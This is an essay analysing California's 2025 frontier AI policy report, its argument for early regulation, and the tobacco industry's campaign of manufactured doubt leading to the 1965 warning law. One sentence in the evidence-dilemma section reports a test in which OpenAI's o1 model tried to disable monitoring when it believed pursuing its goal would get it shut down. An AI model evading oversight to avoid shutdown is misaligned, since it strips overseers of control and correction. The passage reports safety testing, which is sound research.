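# Tobacco, Oil and the Early Internet as Historical Cases in California's 2025 Report on Frontier AI

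## The California report and why it turned to history

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), examines how a state might regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In March 2025 these included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek's R1. A group of academics wrote the report at the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and published it on 17 June 2025. Most of it covers what companies should disclose, who should check those disclosures, how to record accidents and which firms the rules should apply to. A long earlier section uses the history of cigarette makers, oil companies and the designers of the early internet to argue that governments can have good reason to act early, by imposing legal duties before the harm they address is widely visible.

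The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models wrote the report. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing and data science at the University of California, Berkeley. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers, and another 18 people advised or helped draft the report. All contributed as individual scholars, not on behalf of their institutions.

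### A veto and a commission

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of large AI models, and the companies that supply their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train.

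Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to its reliance on model size. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, more specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where a system was used, so a large model doing something trivial would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions. He agreed with Wiener that the state needed to act, writing that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he would not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis" behind it, roughly a data-based study of where AI capabilities are heading. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently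 absurd".

Neither man wanted to wait for a disaster, but they disagreed about what counts as evidence before one happens, and the working group inherited that disagreement. On the day of the veto, Newsom asked Li, Cuéllar and Chayes to help the state develop "workable guardrails", with a focus on the trajectory analysis he had found missing (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Li had already criticised SB 1047, as Engadget noted in *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

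In *Update from the Co-Leads*, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes (2024) promised a draft in the first quarter of 2025 and a final version by summer, and the group met both deadlines. The draft came out on 18 March 2025, and the Office of the Governor of California presented it in *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), which passed on the authors' invitation to comment. CalMatters, a news outlet that covers the state's politics, reported that the draft was earning praise and that it pushed lawmakers towards more transparency in how companies build and run their models. The group received more than 60 responses, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society.

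By the time the final version came out, President Trump was promoting a spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented the report as part of California's response. The working group had also revised its historical section to cover in more detail the conflicts between state and federal rules, which matter a good deal in the tobacco case.

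Bommasani and colleagues say that the report "does not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation", and they offer eight general principles under the motto "trust but verify". Lawmakers still used it. Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, exactly a year after the veto, and the Office of the Governor of California (2025) described that law as building on the report's recommendations.

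### The evidence dilemma

Newsom had asked for empirical evidence about a technology whose worst effects, if they ever come, lie in the future. The working group took its account of this difficulty, called the "evidence dilemma," from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The survey recommends no specific policies. AI capabilities can change faster than researchers can study their effects, so governments often have to decide with little evidence. Measures adopted early may be useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for better evidence, the harm may arrive first, and a sudden jump in capability could leave them no way to limit it.

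A year later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described the first of these dangers in stronger terms in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, writing that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and that some measures may do harm. This makes early action harder to justify, because a useless rule can do much more harm if it lasts than if a legislature soon repeals it. Rules may become hard to change for much the same reasons that technical designs do.

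The dilemma does not apply equally to every risk. The working group read the 2025 survey as showing clear evidence of harm from scams, fake intimate imagery, biased or unreliable output and privacy breaches. It found partial but growing evidence for large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control over AI systems. Experts looking at the same evidence on this second group disagreed widely. Some thought the danger was decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues counted cybersecurity among the areas with robust empirical evidence, but they still had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities.

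A government that accepts only observed harm as evidence has already chosen to wait on any risk that has not yet materialised. Bommasani and colleagues therefore wanted a wider definition of evidence. They point out that evidence-based policy in medicine has often put randomised trials first, but that medicine has much stronger scientific foundations than the study of AI, where even the methods for measuring a model's abilities are immature. They count as evidence any systematic analysis that attends to emerging science and to the setting in which people use the technology. Most of their attention goes to historical comparisons and to modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which researchers put a system under artificial pressure to see how it might behave later. In one such test, which OpenAI reported for its o1 model, researchers led the model to believe that they were monitoring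 it and that pursuing its goal would get it shut down. It tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time.

The group's favourite example is the atomic bomb. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. That is true, but the example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the prediction rests on well-tested physics, and no comparable theory connects the training of an AI model to its effects on society. Predictions about AI have to rely partly on history and simulation, which are less reliable guides. The report seems to take this into account. It advises policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. It focuses mostly on rules that would produce evidence, such as disclosure by companies, access for outside researchers, and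 a system for reporting accidents. Such rules can be worth having even if the feared harm never comes, because finding out whether a risk is real requires evidence.

The working group had a second motive for loosening the standard of proof. It cites Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), whose *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* describes calls for more evidence as an old way of delaying regulation and gives tobacco and fossil fuels as examples. Several of the report's authors, including all three leaders and both lead writers, discussed the same two industries in an article in the journal *Science* on 31 July 2025. They warned that people had at times used the language of evidence-based policy to justify inaction. Tobacco companies had played up inconclusive studies, and fossil fuel companies had misled the public about climate change although their own internal reports anticipated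 severe harm. The article's remedies also resemble the report's, including testing before release and legal protection for outside researchers. Because the article makes the same argument as the report and shares so many of its authors, it adds no independent support.

### Six cases and their lessons

Section 2 of the report contains three long cases, on the internet, consumer products and energy, and three short ones.

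The internet comes first because it illustrates path dependence, in which an early choice makes later alternatives more expensive and so persists even after people know its drawbacks. Engineers designed the first internet protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another, and those conventions still affect the cost of securing the network. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that safety belongs in the first design, and they add that the chance to put it there can lapse. Such a chance is called a policy window, a limited period in which a rule is easier or cheaper to adopt than it will be later. For example, a rule on the height of stairs costs almost nothing to follow while a house is being designed, but a great deal once people live in it. The group also concludes from the internet case that where legislators write no rules, oversight falls to the courts, which apply older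 laws one lawsuit or prosecution at a time.

The consumer products case opens with praise for non-prescription medicines, bicycles and the iPhone, but its argument rests mainly on tobacco. Tobacco illustrates information asymmetry, in which a company knows more about its product's risks than regulators or the public do. A cigarette maker that has run its own experiments on smoke and kept the results private knows things that neither a smoker nor a health department can look up. The report therefore favors transparency, but it cautions that disclosure alone is not enough, because a company can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available. It also argues that transparency is in companies' own interest, because secrecy about a harmful product tends to end in expensive litigation. A firm that has published its safety practices and let others verify them has less to fear from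 lawsuits.

The energy case supports the "verify" half of the motto. Oil companies did their own climate research while presenting the science to the public as uncertain, and the working group thinks third-party assessment would have helped. In third-party assessment, people whom a company does not control check its safety claims. A university laboratory that tests a model for dangerous knowledge without any contract with the developer qualifies, but a consultant on the developer's payroll does not, however good the work. Bommasani and colleagues see three advantages in this kind of assessment, namely independence, the number of people willing to test models, and the variety of their backgrounds. They also use the energy case as evidence that simulations can give useful warning of harm before anyone has observed it.

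The short cases illustrate how regulation can go well. Pesticide rules combine fines with financial support for safer methods. Building codes are extremely prescriptive, yet, as the authors remark, "homes get built every day". Seat belts save lives without making cars any worse at carrying people, although the United States required them only after years of argument and resistance from manufacturers. The lesson is that an industry can thrive under rules that have a specific purpose and leave the product's main benefit alone. The authors also mention limits to the comparison with AI. A state can enforce a building code within its borders much more easily than it can enforce rules on software, and drivers can reduce their own risk by buckling up, whereas nobody can opt out of the effects of AI on a whole society.

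### What a historical comparison can establish

In each case, the working group looked for critical junctures, moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. It drew on newspapers, journal articles and government documents from the time, and supplemented them with later scholarship. It cites two sources for its method. One is the political scientist John Gerring, who has written on case studies, in which researchers examine one case closely to learn about a wider class of cases. The other is a 1996 volume by Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if one thing had been different.

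The report claims that stronger third-party assessment could have helped policymakers make better decisions in the energy case, which is hard to check. The claim assumes that someone at the time could have ordered the assessment, that the assessors would have found what the companies had found, and that legislators would have been willing to act on it. The last assumption looks weakest because, by the working group's own account, the companies' internal findings agreed with independent academics' projections, so policymakers lacked something other than information. Outside confirmation that the industry privately agreed might still have made a difference, since the companies could no longer have maintained their public position, but that is a narrower claim than the report's.

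A single well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. If one company knew of a grave risk and denied it for years, it is a mistake to design regulation on the assumption that companies never do this. A case can also show how the conduct happened, which helps regulators know where to look, but it cannot show how often such conduct happens. Estimating that would require data on all the industries that held private knowledge of a risk, including those that disclosed it, and the working group has six cases that it chose itself. It explains how it picked moments within the cases but gives no rule for picking the cases. All three long cases involve dangers that proved real and governments that responded late or weakly. None of the six is an early rule against a danger that turned out to be small, which one would need to estimate the harm done by regulating too soon. Some people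 who commented on the March draft also objected to the selection because they thought it generally described policy successes and left out failures, and they proposed other cases.

A company's denial that its product is harmful is evidence of danger only if companies with harmful products deny harm more often, or in a different manner, than companies with harmless ones. Tobacco companies disputed the evidence against cigarettes, which were deadly, but a company with a harmless product will also dispute a charge that it is harmful. The report includes no companies of this second kind for comparison.

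Scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons have run into similar trouble. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of their work, mentions the "n=1 problem" and possible biases in the historical record. Nuclear weapons have only one history, so it is hard to tell which parts were inevitable and which were luck. The tobacco record is biased too, because lawsuits exposed much of what the companies knew. An industry that nobody sued has left a thinner record, whether it behaved well or badly. The review still finds that, beyond ready-made policies, the nuclear comparison can supply concepts and warnings. One warning is the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The review treats it as a caution against schemes that lock in one side's technological lead.

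Bommasani and colleagues write that they do not mean to suggest that AI development follows "the same trajectory or incentives" as the earlier industries, or that frontier AI companies have the same motives as tobacco and oil firms. They note that many AI companies have acknowledged the need for transparency and that many have published safety frameworks, which define thresholds of danger and the precautions the companies will take if those thresholds are crossed. They add that only time will tell whether the companies live up to these statements. Some commenters wanted them to go further and credit AI companies with being more cooperative than tobacco and fossil fuel companies ever were.

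The disclaimer does not weaken the argument as far as motives are concerned, because a company can mislead the public through wishful thinking as well as malice, and an outside check catches both. But the working group's case for third-party assessment does depend on incentives. The lesson from tobacco and oil carries over only if AI developers also know more than anyone else about their products and have a commercial interest in how others judge them. Elsewhere in the report, the working group writes that developers "possess the most holistic information" about capabilities and risks, and that those with a commercial stake should not control risk evaluations alone.

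## Tobacco: how cigarette makers disputed evidence they had confirmed

Tobacco is the working group's main example of information asymmetry. The cigarette makers misled people about their private research, but they were never the only ones who knew the most important fact about cigarettes, that they cause lung cancer. Outside researchers established this and published their evidence in leading medical journals from 1950 onwards. The companies put most of their effort into disputing that evidence, and a disclosure rule, which requires a company to publish what it knows, does not stop it from disputing outside research.

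### The studies of the 1950s

Lung cancer was almost unknown as a cause of death in 1900. By 1935 it killed an estimated 4,000 Americans a year, and a decade later the estimates had nearly tripled. Smoking had risen first, from about 49 cigarettes per person a year in 1900 to over 1,300 in 1930 and over 3,000 in 1950. These figures come from *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D.*, testimony that Brandt, a historian of medicine at Harvard, wrote as the government's expert witness in a federal lawsuit against the cigarette companies. His judgements therefore come from one side of the case, but he quotes the companies' own papers at length, and those are useful evidence whoever presents them.

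The parallel rise in smoking and lung cancer was weak evidence that one caused the other, since doctors also attributed the increase in lung cancer to better diagnosis, longer lives, cars and asphalt roads. In the 1930s, surgeons such as Alton Ochsner in New Orleans had noticed that nearly all their lung cancer patients smoked, but so did many healthy people. To settle the question, researchers had to systematically compare people who had lung cancer with people who didn't.

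Ernst Wynder, a medical student in St. Louis, and Evarts Graham, the surgeon who had first removed a whole lung, began a study of smoking and lung cancer in 1948. Graham smoked heavily and doubted that cigarettes were to blame. They collected smoking histories from 684 lung cancer patients in hospitals around the country, confirmed each diagnosis under the microscope, and compared the patients with similar people who did not have the disease. In this kind of study, called a case-control study, researchers start with people who are already ill and look back for what sets them apart. Wynder and Graham found that lung cancer was very unusual among non-smokers and that the patients tended to be heavy smokers. In May 1950 they wrote in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that smoking could not be the only cause, but that they were strongly tempted to blame long and heavy cigarette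 use for part of the increase in lung cancer.

Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, one of Britain's leading medical statisticians, published a similar study in the *British Medical Journal* the same year. (Bommasani and colleagues call the pair "Doll and Bradford", but Bradford was Hill's middle name.) They had data on almost 650 lung cancer patients, nearly all of them smokers. Doll and Hill did not tell the interviewers who had cancer, so that they would not question the sick more closely than the healthy. They also checked that the smoking had come before the disease and looked for other differences between the two groups. They concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in causing lung cancer. By 1952 they had nearly 1,500 cases and had found no other explanation, even after considering the use of petrol lighters.

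Case-control studies can mislead because ill people may exaggerate how much they smoked. So researchers recorded people's smoking habits first and then tracked who died of what. Doll and Hill did this with some 40,000 British doctors and found that heavy smokers died of lung cancer at 24 times the rate of non-smokers. In the United States, E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn followed more than 200,000 men for the American Cancer Society, about 12,000 of whom died in just under four years. They found a similar excess of lung cancer among the smokers, as well as more heart disease, and estimated that smoking might account for up to 40% of smokers' deaths.

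Their first results, published in 1954, showed a 52% higher death rate among smokers, according to Bommasani and colleagues, who cite a 2008 book on industry tactics rather than the study itself. The increase is much smaller than 24-fold because it covers deaths from all causes, most of which were not lung cancer. The figure is at least in the right range, since a government committee that reviewed more studies ten years later put the increase at about 70%.

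In December 1953 Wynder and Graham reported a laboratory experiment in which 58% of mice developed cancerous tumours after Wynder painted tar from cigarette smoke on their backs. By then *Reader's Digest* had run an article called "Cancer by the Carton", and cigarette sales and tobacco share prices were falling. Joseph Garland, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, had written that September that the link was strong enough to count as proof in the everyday sense. He thought a food contaminant with the same evidence against it would have prompted quick countermeasures if it were not habit-forming and had no "financial empire" advertising it.

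### The plan made at the Plaza Hotel

On 14 December 1953 the heads of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, along with executives from Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm. Only Liggett declined to come. The company heads had not met as a group since 1939, when they stopped after a conviction for price-fixing, and Brandt takes their willingness to risk meeting again as a sign of how frightened they were. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to the 15th. By Brandt's account, four of the executives met again that day and accepted Hill & Knowlton's programme.

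The executives planned a public information committee to tell people that the dangers were unproven. John Hill, the firm's founder, thought this would look self-serving. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how he persuaded them that supporting science was better than shunning it. The planned committee became the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Timothy Hartnett, president of Brown & Williamson, wrote on 15 December that research could be "only half an answer" and that public relations was the other half. He also foresaw the problem of how to handle research that turned out badly for the companies.

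Hill & Knowlton also advised that no company should hint that its brand was less risky than the others. Until then they had done so constantly. Old Gold promised "not a cough in a carload", and Philip Morris paid researchers to show that its smoke irritated the throat less than its rivals' did. These claims were mostly nonsense, but a company with cleaner smoke would have had commercial reasons to tell the public what was in its rivals' smoke. The companies agreed not to expose one another, although they were the only parties with both the laboratories and the motive to do so.

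The campaign opened on 4 January 1954 with a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (Tobacco Industry Research Committee, 1954) began with the experiments on mice, which it said cancer researchers did not regard as conclusive. It dismissed the much stronger studies of people in a single point, claiming that the statistics could apply just as well to many other features of modern life. It added that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities did not agree on one, and that there was no proof that smoking was a cause. The sponsors promised to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", led by a scientist of unimpeachable integrity and advised by a board with no interest in the industry.

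The advertisement is an early and skilful example of manufactured doubt, a deliberate effort to make settled or strengthening evidence look uncertain. Much of it was hard to refute. Cancer does have many causes, some eminent scientists did question the studies in 1954, and whether there was "proof" depended on how one defined it. The sponsors also wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." Epidemiologists could not test this claim because it was about what the sponsors believed, and only the companies' internal papers could show whether it was true.

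### Research that avoided the question

The research committee's first chairman was Hartnett, who had just retired from Brown & Williamson. Its executive director, W. T. Hoyt, had no scientific training and came from Hill & Knowlton, whose staff sat in on the scientific advisory board's meetings for ten years. A group of industry lawyers oversaw the whole operation with lawsuits in mind. In April 1955 Hoyt described the committee's two purposes as research and public relations, and wrote that the aim was for the public to look to the committee for answers "rather than to others".

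The committee funded genuine scientific research, mostly on the basic biology of cancer, heredity and environmental causes other than smoking. Its scientific director, the biologist C. C. Little, had been president of the University of Michigan and had founded a well-known research laboratory. He favoured the idea that cancer depended on a person's constitution, and he called himself "an ultraconservative about cause and effect relationships". He argued that studies focused on cigarettes might delay the discovery of cancer's true origins.

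The industry did not need to bribe Little to say this, because it could fund honest scientists whose views already suited it. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this practice "industrial selection". The money lets these scientists publish more and rise further than they otherwise would, so the balance of opinion seems to shift without anyone faking a result. The paper also describes a related tactic, funding sound research on other causes of the same harm. The tobacco industry, for example, promoted work on asbestos, which does cause lung cancer. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing conflicts of interest*, treats such ties between companies and academics as the core of the strategy, because the controversy depended on scientists who appeared independent.

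The industry could quote two formidable sceptics. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that some inherited trait might make people both want to smoke and prone to lung cancer. Joseph Berkson, who ran the statistics unit at the Mayo Clinic, pointed to possible bias in how the studies chose their subjects, and found it suspicious that smoking seemed to cause so many different diseases. These were serious objections at the time, and Doll and Hill tried to answer them. They asked why lung cancer had become so much more common within a few decades if an inherited trait caused it.

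In 1959 Jerome Cornfield of the National Cancer Institute and five other researchers gave a more general answer. A hidden trait can explain away the risk of smoking only if it is at least as strongly tied to lung cancer as smoking is. If smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, people with the trait must have at least nine times the risk of people without it. Nobody had found or even proposed a trait with so strong a link. The researchers also answered Berkson's suspicion by pointing out that the London fog of 1952 had raised deaths from several diseases at once, and nobody took this as a reason to doubt that the fog had caused them. Fisher and Berkson both later worked for the industry as paid consultants.

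The committee kept quoting them. It also sent doctors and dentists a periodical called *Tobacco and Health*, whose circulation eventually passed 500,000. In 1958 the companies set up a second body, the Tobacco Institute, to lobby and to attack critics more harshly than a research organisation could. A lawyer for the institute explained that separating the two roles would also keep Little "untainted in his ivory tower", since he might one day have to testify in court. In November 1959 Surgeon General Leroy Burney published a review that named smoking as the main cause of the rise in lung cancer. Hill & Knowlton had learned what was in it beforehand, and reporters received the industry's reply in time to print the two together.

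The tobacco industry kept paying for scholarship for decades. The first book it sponsored came out in 1960, and by the 1970s companies were covertly funding social scientists to stir up debate about the benefits of smoking, according to *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes*.

### What the companies knew

Claude Teague, a research scientist at R. J. Reynolds, surveyed the medical literature in February 1953, ten months before the Plaza meeting. He concluded that studies of patients "tend to confirm" the relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. At least one company therefore had a fair summary of the evidence when it signed the "Frank Statement". The survey is not evidence of secret knowledge, because Teague was summarising work that anyone with access to a medical library could read.

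In 1956 Alan Rodgman, a chemist at the same company, isolated several polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons from the smoke of ordinary Camels. Some compounds of this family cause cancer in animals, and one of those he found, benzpyrene, was known to be highly carcinogenic. Outside scientists had already reported such compounds in smoke, but they had identified them by how the samples absorbed ultraviolet light, which critics said was not definitive. Rodgman wrote that his results disposed of this objection. By 1959 he had identified about thirty of the hydrocarbons, including eight that caused skin cancer in mice and three that no one else had yet reported. He noted that outside researchers had first reported a positive isolation of benzpyrene in April of that year.

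Reynolds was about three years ahead of the published science on this point, which is a long time to withhold a finding about a product that millions of people inhale every day. Still, Rodgman had shown only that smoke contained carcinogens, which outsiders already suspected with good reason. The best evidence that smoking gave people lung cancer was in the medical journals.

The scientists' private opinions are stronger evidence against the companies than their data. In 1958 three researchers from British tobacco companies toured the United States and met research directors at the big American firms, members of the research committee's advisory board, and experts in universities and government. They reported that, with one exception, everyone they met believed smoking causes lung cancer, at least in the sense of being an indispensable link in the chain of events. Most thought smoke was a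 direct but very weak carcinogen. Brandt reads this as a consensus within the industry, but the visitors had also talked to outsiders, so their report doesn't isolate the views of company scientists. They also noted that American scientists in general were not unanimous. Even so, their report is very hard to reconcile with the industry's claims to newspapers that the question was open.

Rodgman returned to the subject in 1962, calling the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". He also asked whether a company that pleads "not guilty" can morally justify withholding data because publishing it might cost the company money.

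In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, expected a forthcoming government committee report on smoking to find against the industry. He wanted the companies to drop Little's "not proven" position and pay for a new research body, lavishly funded and outside their control, that would work with the Surgeon General and the cancer charities. He wrote that the industry's existing research committee would not do because it "was conceived as a public relations gesture". He admitted that his plan might hurt the companies in court, but he was willing to take that risk. The industry was unwilling to take it and kept its public position.

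That decision complicates the working group's argument that openness protects companies from ruinous lawsuits, because the cigarette companies concluded that admitting the danger would help the people suing them. The costs did come, but 35 years later, when the men at the Plaza had long since retired. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that companies often admit a fault when they can afford to fix it. Companies are most tempted to hide a finding when no fix would save their profits, as was the case for the cigarette makers. The working group's argument is therefore least convincing for the products where openness is most needed.

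### The Surgeon General's report and the years after

Surgeon General Luther Terry, Burney's successor, designed his committee to avoid accusations of bias. He drew up a list of about 150 scientists with no known public position on smoking, and let several health organisations and the Tobacco Institute strike off any name without giving a reason. Five of the ten men he appointed smoked cigarettes, a pipe or cigars at least occasionally. The committee met nine times in just over a year and reviewed a literature of about 7,000 articles, but did no new experiments. Terry limited its task to judging how smoking affected health, and left the question of what the government should do to a later stage.

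The committee used five tests to judge whether a statistical association was causal. Different studies, using different methods, should find the same association. It should be strong, and specific enough that having the disease is a good guide to whether someone was exposed. The exposure should come before the disease, and the causal explanation should fit what biologists know about the disease. Smoking did well on all five. Average smokers had nine to ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at least twenty times. Death rates from all causes rose with the number of cigarettes smoked, from about 40% above those of non-smokers for men who smoked fewer than ten a day to 120% above for men who smoked forty or more. In January 1964 the committee reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men and that the data for women, though less extensive, pointed the same way.

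The committee had invited the cigarette companies to submit any relevant information, but nobody required them to open their files. The committee reached its verdict without needing those files, which became public decades later.

The companies continued to dispute the evidence. In 1968 William Kloepfer, head of public relations at the Tobacco Institute, warned its president that they might be found to be making "false or misleading statements" to sell cigarettes. A few months later Carl Thompson of Hill & Knowlton wrote to Kloepfer about what research stories the industry should send to doctors. He said the best ones cast doubt on the idea that smoking caused disease, and that their headlines should make that point: "Controversy! Other factors! Unknowns!"

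The best-known document of the campaign dates from 1969 and comes from Brown & Williamson's records. "Doubt is our product," its author wrote, because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The fuller passage in *Fake News* adds that doubt was also the means of establishing a controversy. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the line to "one tobacco executive", but the author is unknown. This matters little, because Thompson's memo, whose author is known, gives much the same instruction.

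### How the papers came out

For a long time, outsiders could only guess at this. When Brandt asked to see the Tobacco Institute's historical materials in 1986, an employee told him they were closed to outside researchers. John Hill had given his firm's papers to the Wisconsin Historical Society in 1964, but the client files stayed closed until 1989, and researchers could not use them until archivists had organized them in 1992.

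Whistleblowers and lawsuits brought the big releases of internal documents in the 1990s, and the first research based on them appeared in 1995. According to *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens*, the public did not learn until the 1990s that the companies had lied about how addictive nicotine is. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large British company, which shows that tobacco firms knew their voluntary codes on marketing and labelling did not work. They promoted the codes anyway, partly to avoid binding rules.

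In 1998 the four largest American cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 52 attorneys general from states and territories, ending lawsuits over the cost of treating sick smokers. Bommasani and colleagues estimate the payments over the first 25 years at $200 billion to $240 billion. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts that the agreement dissolved the old research committee, by then called the Council for Tobacco Research, along with the Tobacco Institute and a third body that worked on indoor air. The agreement also required the companies to release some of their internal documents. By the time Brandt testified, more than 40 million pages of tobacco documents were online.

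The working group's account of tobacco ends with a settlement, which resolved the dispute without a court deciding who was right. It leaves out the judgment that supports it best. In the case where Brandt testified, the federal government accused the companies of racketeering, under a law written with organised crime in mind. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major companies had formed a continuing illegal "enterprise" and were likely to keep it going, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*. She also barred them from re-creating the dissolved research bodies in form or function. She heard both sides before ruling against the companies, so her decision is evidence against the view that historians have been unfair to the industry.

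### Hiding evidence and disputing it

The working group is right that the companies deceived the public, but it is less careful about how they did it. Bommasani and colleagues write in one place that the industry was "suppressing independent research" and in another that it "drowned out" such research. Only the second description is accurate, because the independent studies appeared in the world's most prominent medical journals and popular magazines reported them to millions of readers. Bommasani and colleagues also write that in 1954 the companies were privately funding research that reinforced the link to disease. This confuses two separate efforts. The jointly funded programme, which the companies advertised, mostly avoided the question of whether smoking caused disease. Company chemists such as Rodgman did the confirming work, and the important results date from 1956 and after.

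Cigarette companies both hid evidence and disputed it, and the two call for different remedies. A disclosure rule can reveal a hidden test result, but when a company disputes results that are already public, people need a way to judge which side to believe. The companies mainly disputed the evidence on lung cancer. They hid considerably more of the evidence on nicotine, so a disclosure rule might have achieved much more there.

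If Congress had passed such a rule in the early 1950s, Reynolds would have had to publish Rodgman's analysis in 1956, and the industry would have lost one of its stock objections three years sooner. But Hill & Knowlton was good at blunting bad news on the day it broke, and its clients could still have objected that results in mice don't apply to people. The most damaging papers would probably have stayed private, because the report on the 1958 tour, Yeaman's memo and the public relations plans are opinion and advice, which a rule about test results would not have covered. Lawyers obtained such papers because a court can demand private correspondence. Reynolds also might not have let Rodgman do the work. A company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason not to investigate, and Brandt found no evidence that the industry had investigated the health worries of the 1930s and 1940s.

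It is harder to say what smokers would have done. They did react to health news in 1953, when sales fell after magazines covered the story, though no company had disclosed anything. But by US government estimates, cigarette consumption per adult recovered in the later 1950s and peaked at more than 4,000 a year in 1963. It dropped in 1964, the year of the Surgeon General's report. The industry's reassurances presumably contributed to the recovery, but so did advertising, filters and addiction, and their effects cannot be separated using these totals.

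Brandt reports that many physicians who followed the research closely gave up smoking during these years. They had seen no secret documents, but they had read the studies that the industry was disputing and knew enough to judge them. Doctors also watch people die of lung cancer, so the comparison with ordinary smokers is imperfect. Still, it suggests that ordinary smokers lacked reasons to trust the evidence more than they lacked the evidence itself. A confession from the industry would have given them a reason, since nobody could have accused the cigarette companies of exaggerating the danger. A table of hydrocarbons would have done much less to convince them. My best guess is that forced disclosure in the 1950s would have shortened the controversy by a few years and reduced smoking somewhat, with most of the benefit coming from whatever it revealed about addiction.

 

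Bommasani and colleagues concede much of this. They write that "transparency alone is insufficient" and propose independent verification as the remedy. But smokers in the 1950s already had independent verification. In 1957 a study group organised by the main American cancer and heart bodies counted sixteen studies from five countries, all linking smoking to lung cancer, and concluded beyond reasonable doubt that smoking was a cause. Britain's Medical Research Council agreed that year. Terry's committee added an unusually careful procedure and the authority of the federal government, but the argument still continued.

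Tobacco is also an odd case to cite for early action, because by 1950 lung cancer was already killing more American men than cancer of the prostate, colon or stomach. Early action would have meant regulating cigarettes in the 1920s or 1930s, when the evidence consisted of surgeons' impressions and a few statistical studies, and a cautious legislator could reasonably have hesitated. The delay after 1950 was different because Congress did not require even a warning label until 1965, although the 1957 study group had explicitly said that the evidence was adequate for considering public health measures.

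## The 1965 cigarette warning law and the limits it put on the states

Congress first required a health warning on cigarettes in 1965, and the same law barred the states from requiring a different one. Bommasani and colleagues present this as a failure of preemption, which is when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. They write that weaker federal regulation overrode the states' more assertive efforts. They are broadly right, but they misidentify who was responsible for the weak warning, and their one example of a stronger state rule had failed years before Congress acted.

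### From the 1964 rule to the 1965 Act

When the Surgeon General's committee reported in January 1964, no American law required cigarette companies to mention health on their packs or in their advertisements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, set out to change this. In June it found that the manufacturers had made "no effort whatever" to tell the public about the evidence against smoking (Bailey 2004, *From "Informed Choice" to "Social Hygiene"*).

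The FTC's proposed warning said that smoking was dangerous to health and might cause death from cancer and other diseases. It would have appeared on packs from January 1965 and in advertisements from July, and each pack would also have listed the tar and nicotine in its smoke. The companies first got the dates postponed and then persuaded Congress to replace the rule. The law passed in July 1965 required one line on each pack: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." This warning did not mention death or cancer, and the law required nothing in advertisements.

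The industry could win this fight because of its support in Congress, where its supporters chaired a third of House committees and a quarter of Senate committees. Bailey puts the industry's size at $8 billion, with about two million people depending on it directly or indirectly for work. The American Medical Association might have been a powerful opponent, but it refused to endorse the Surgeon General's findings or the FTC's labels. It was trying to defeat Medicare, the proposed public health insurance for older people, and did not want to offend legislators from tobacco states.

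According to the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*, public concern had convinced the cigarette companies that Congress would act, so they agreed to a weak label on condition that the law kept warnings out of advertising. The companies also continued their campaign of doubt by bringing doctors to the hearings to testify that there was no real evidence against cigarettes. By then, though, the campaign mattered less than the bargaining over who could regulate.

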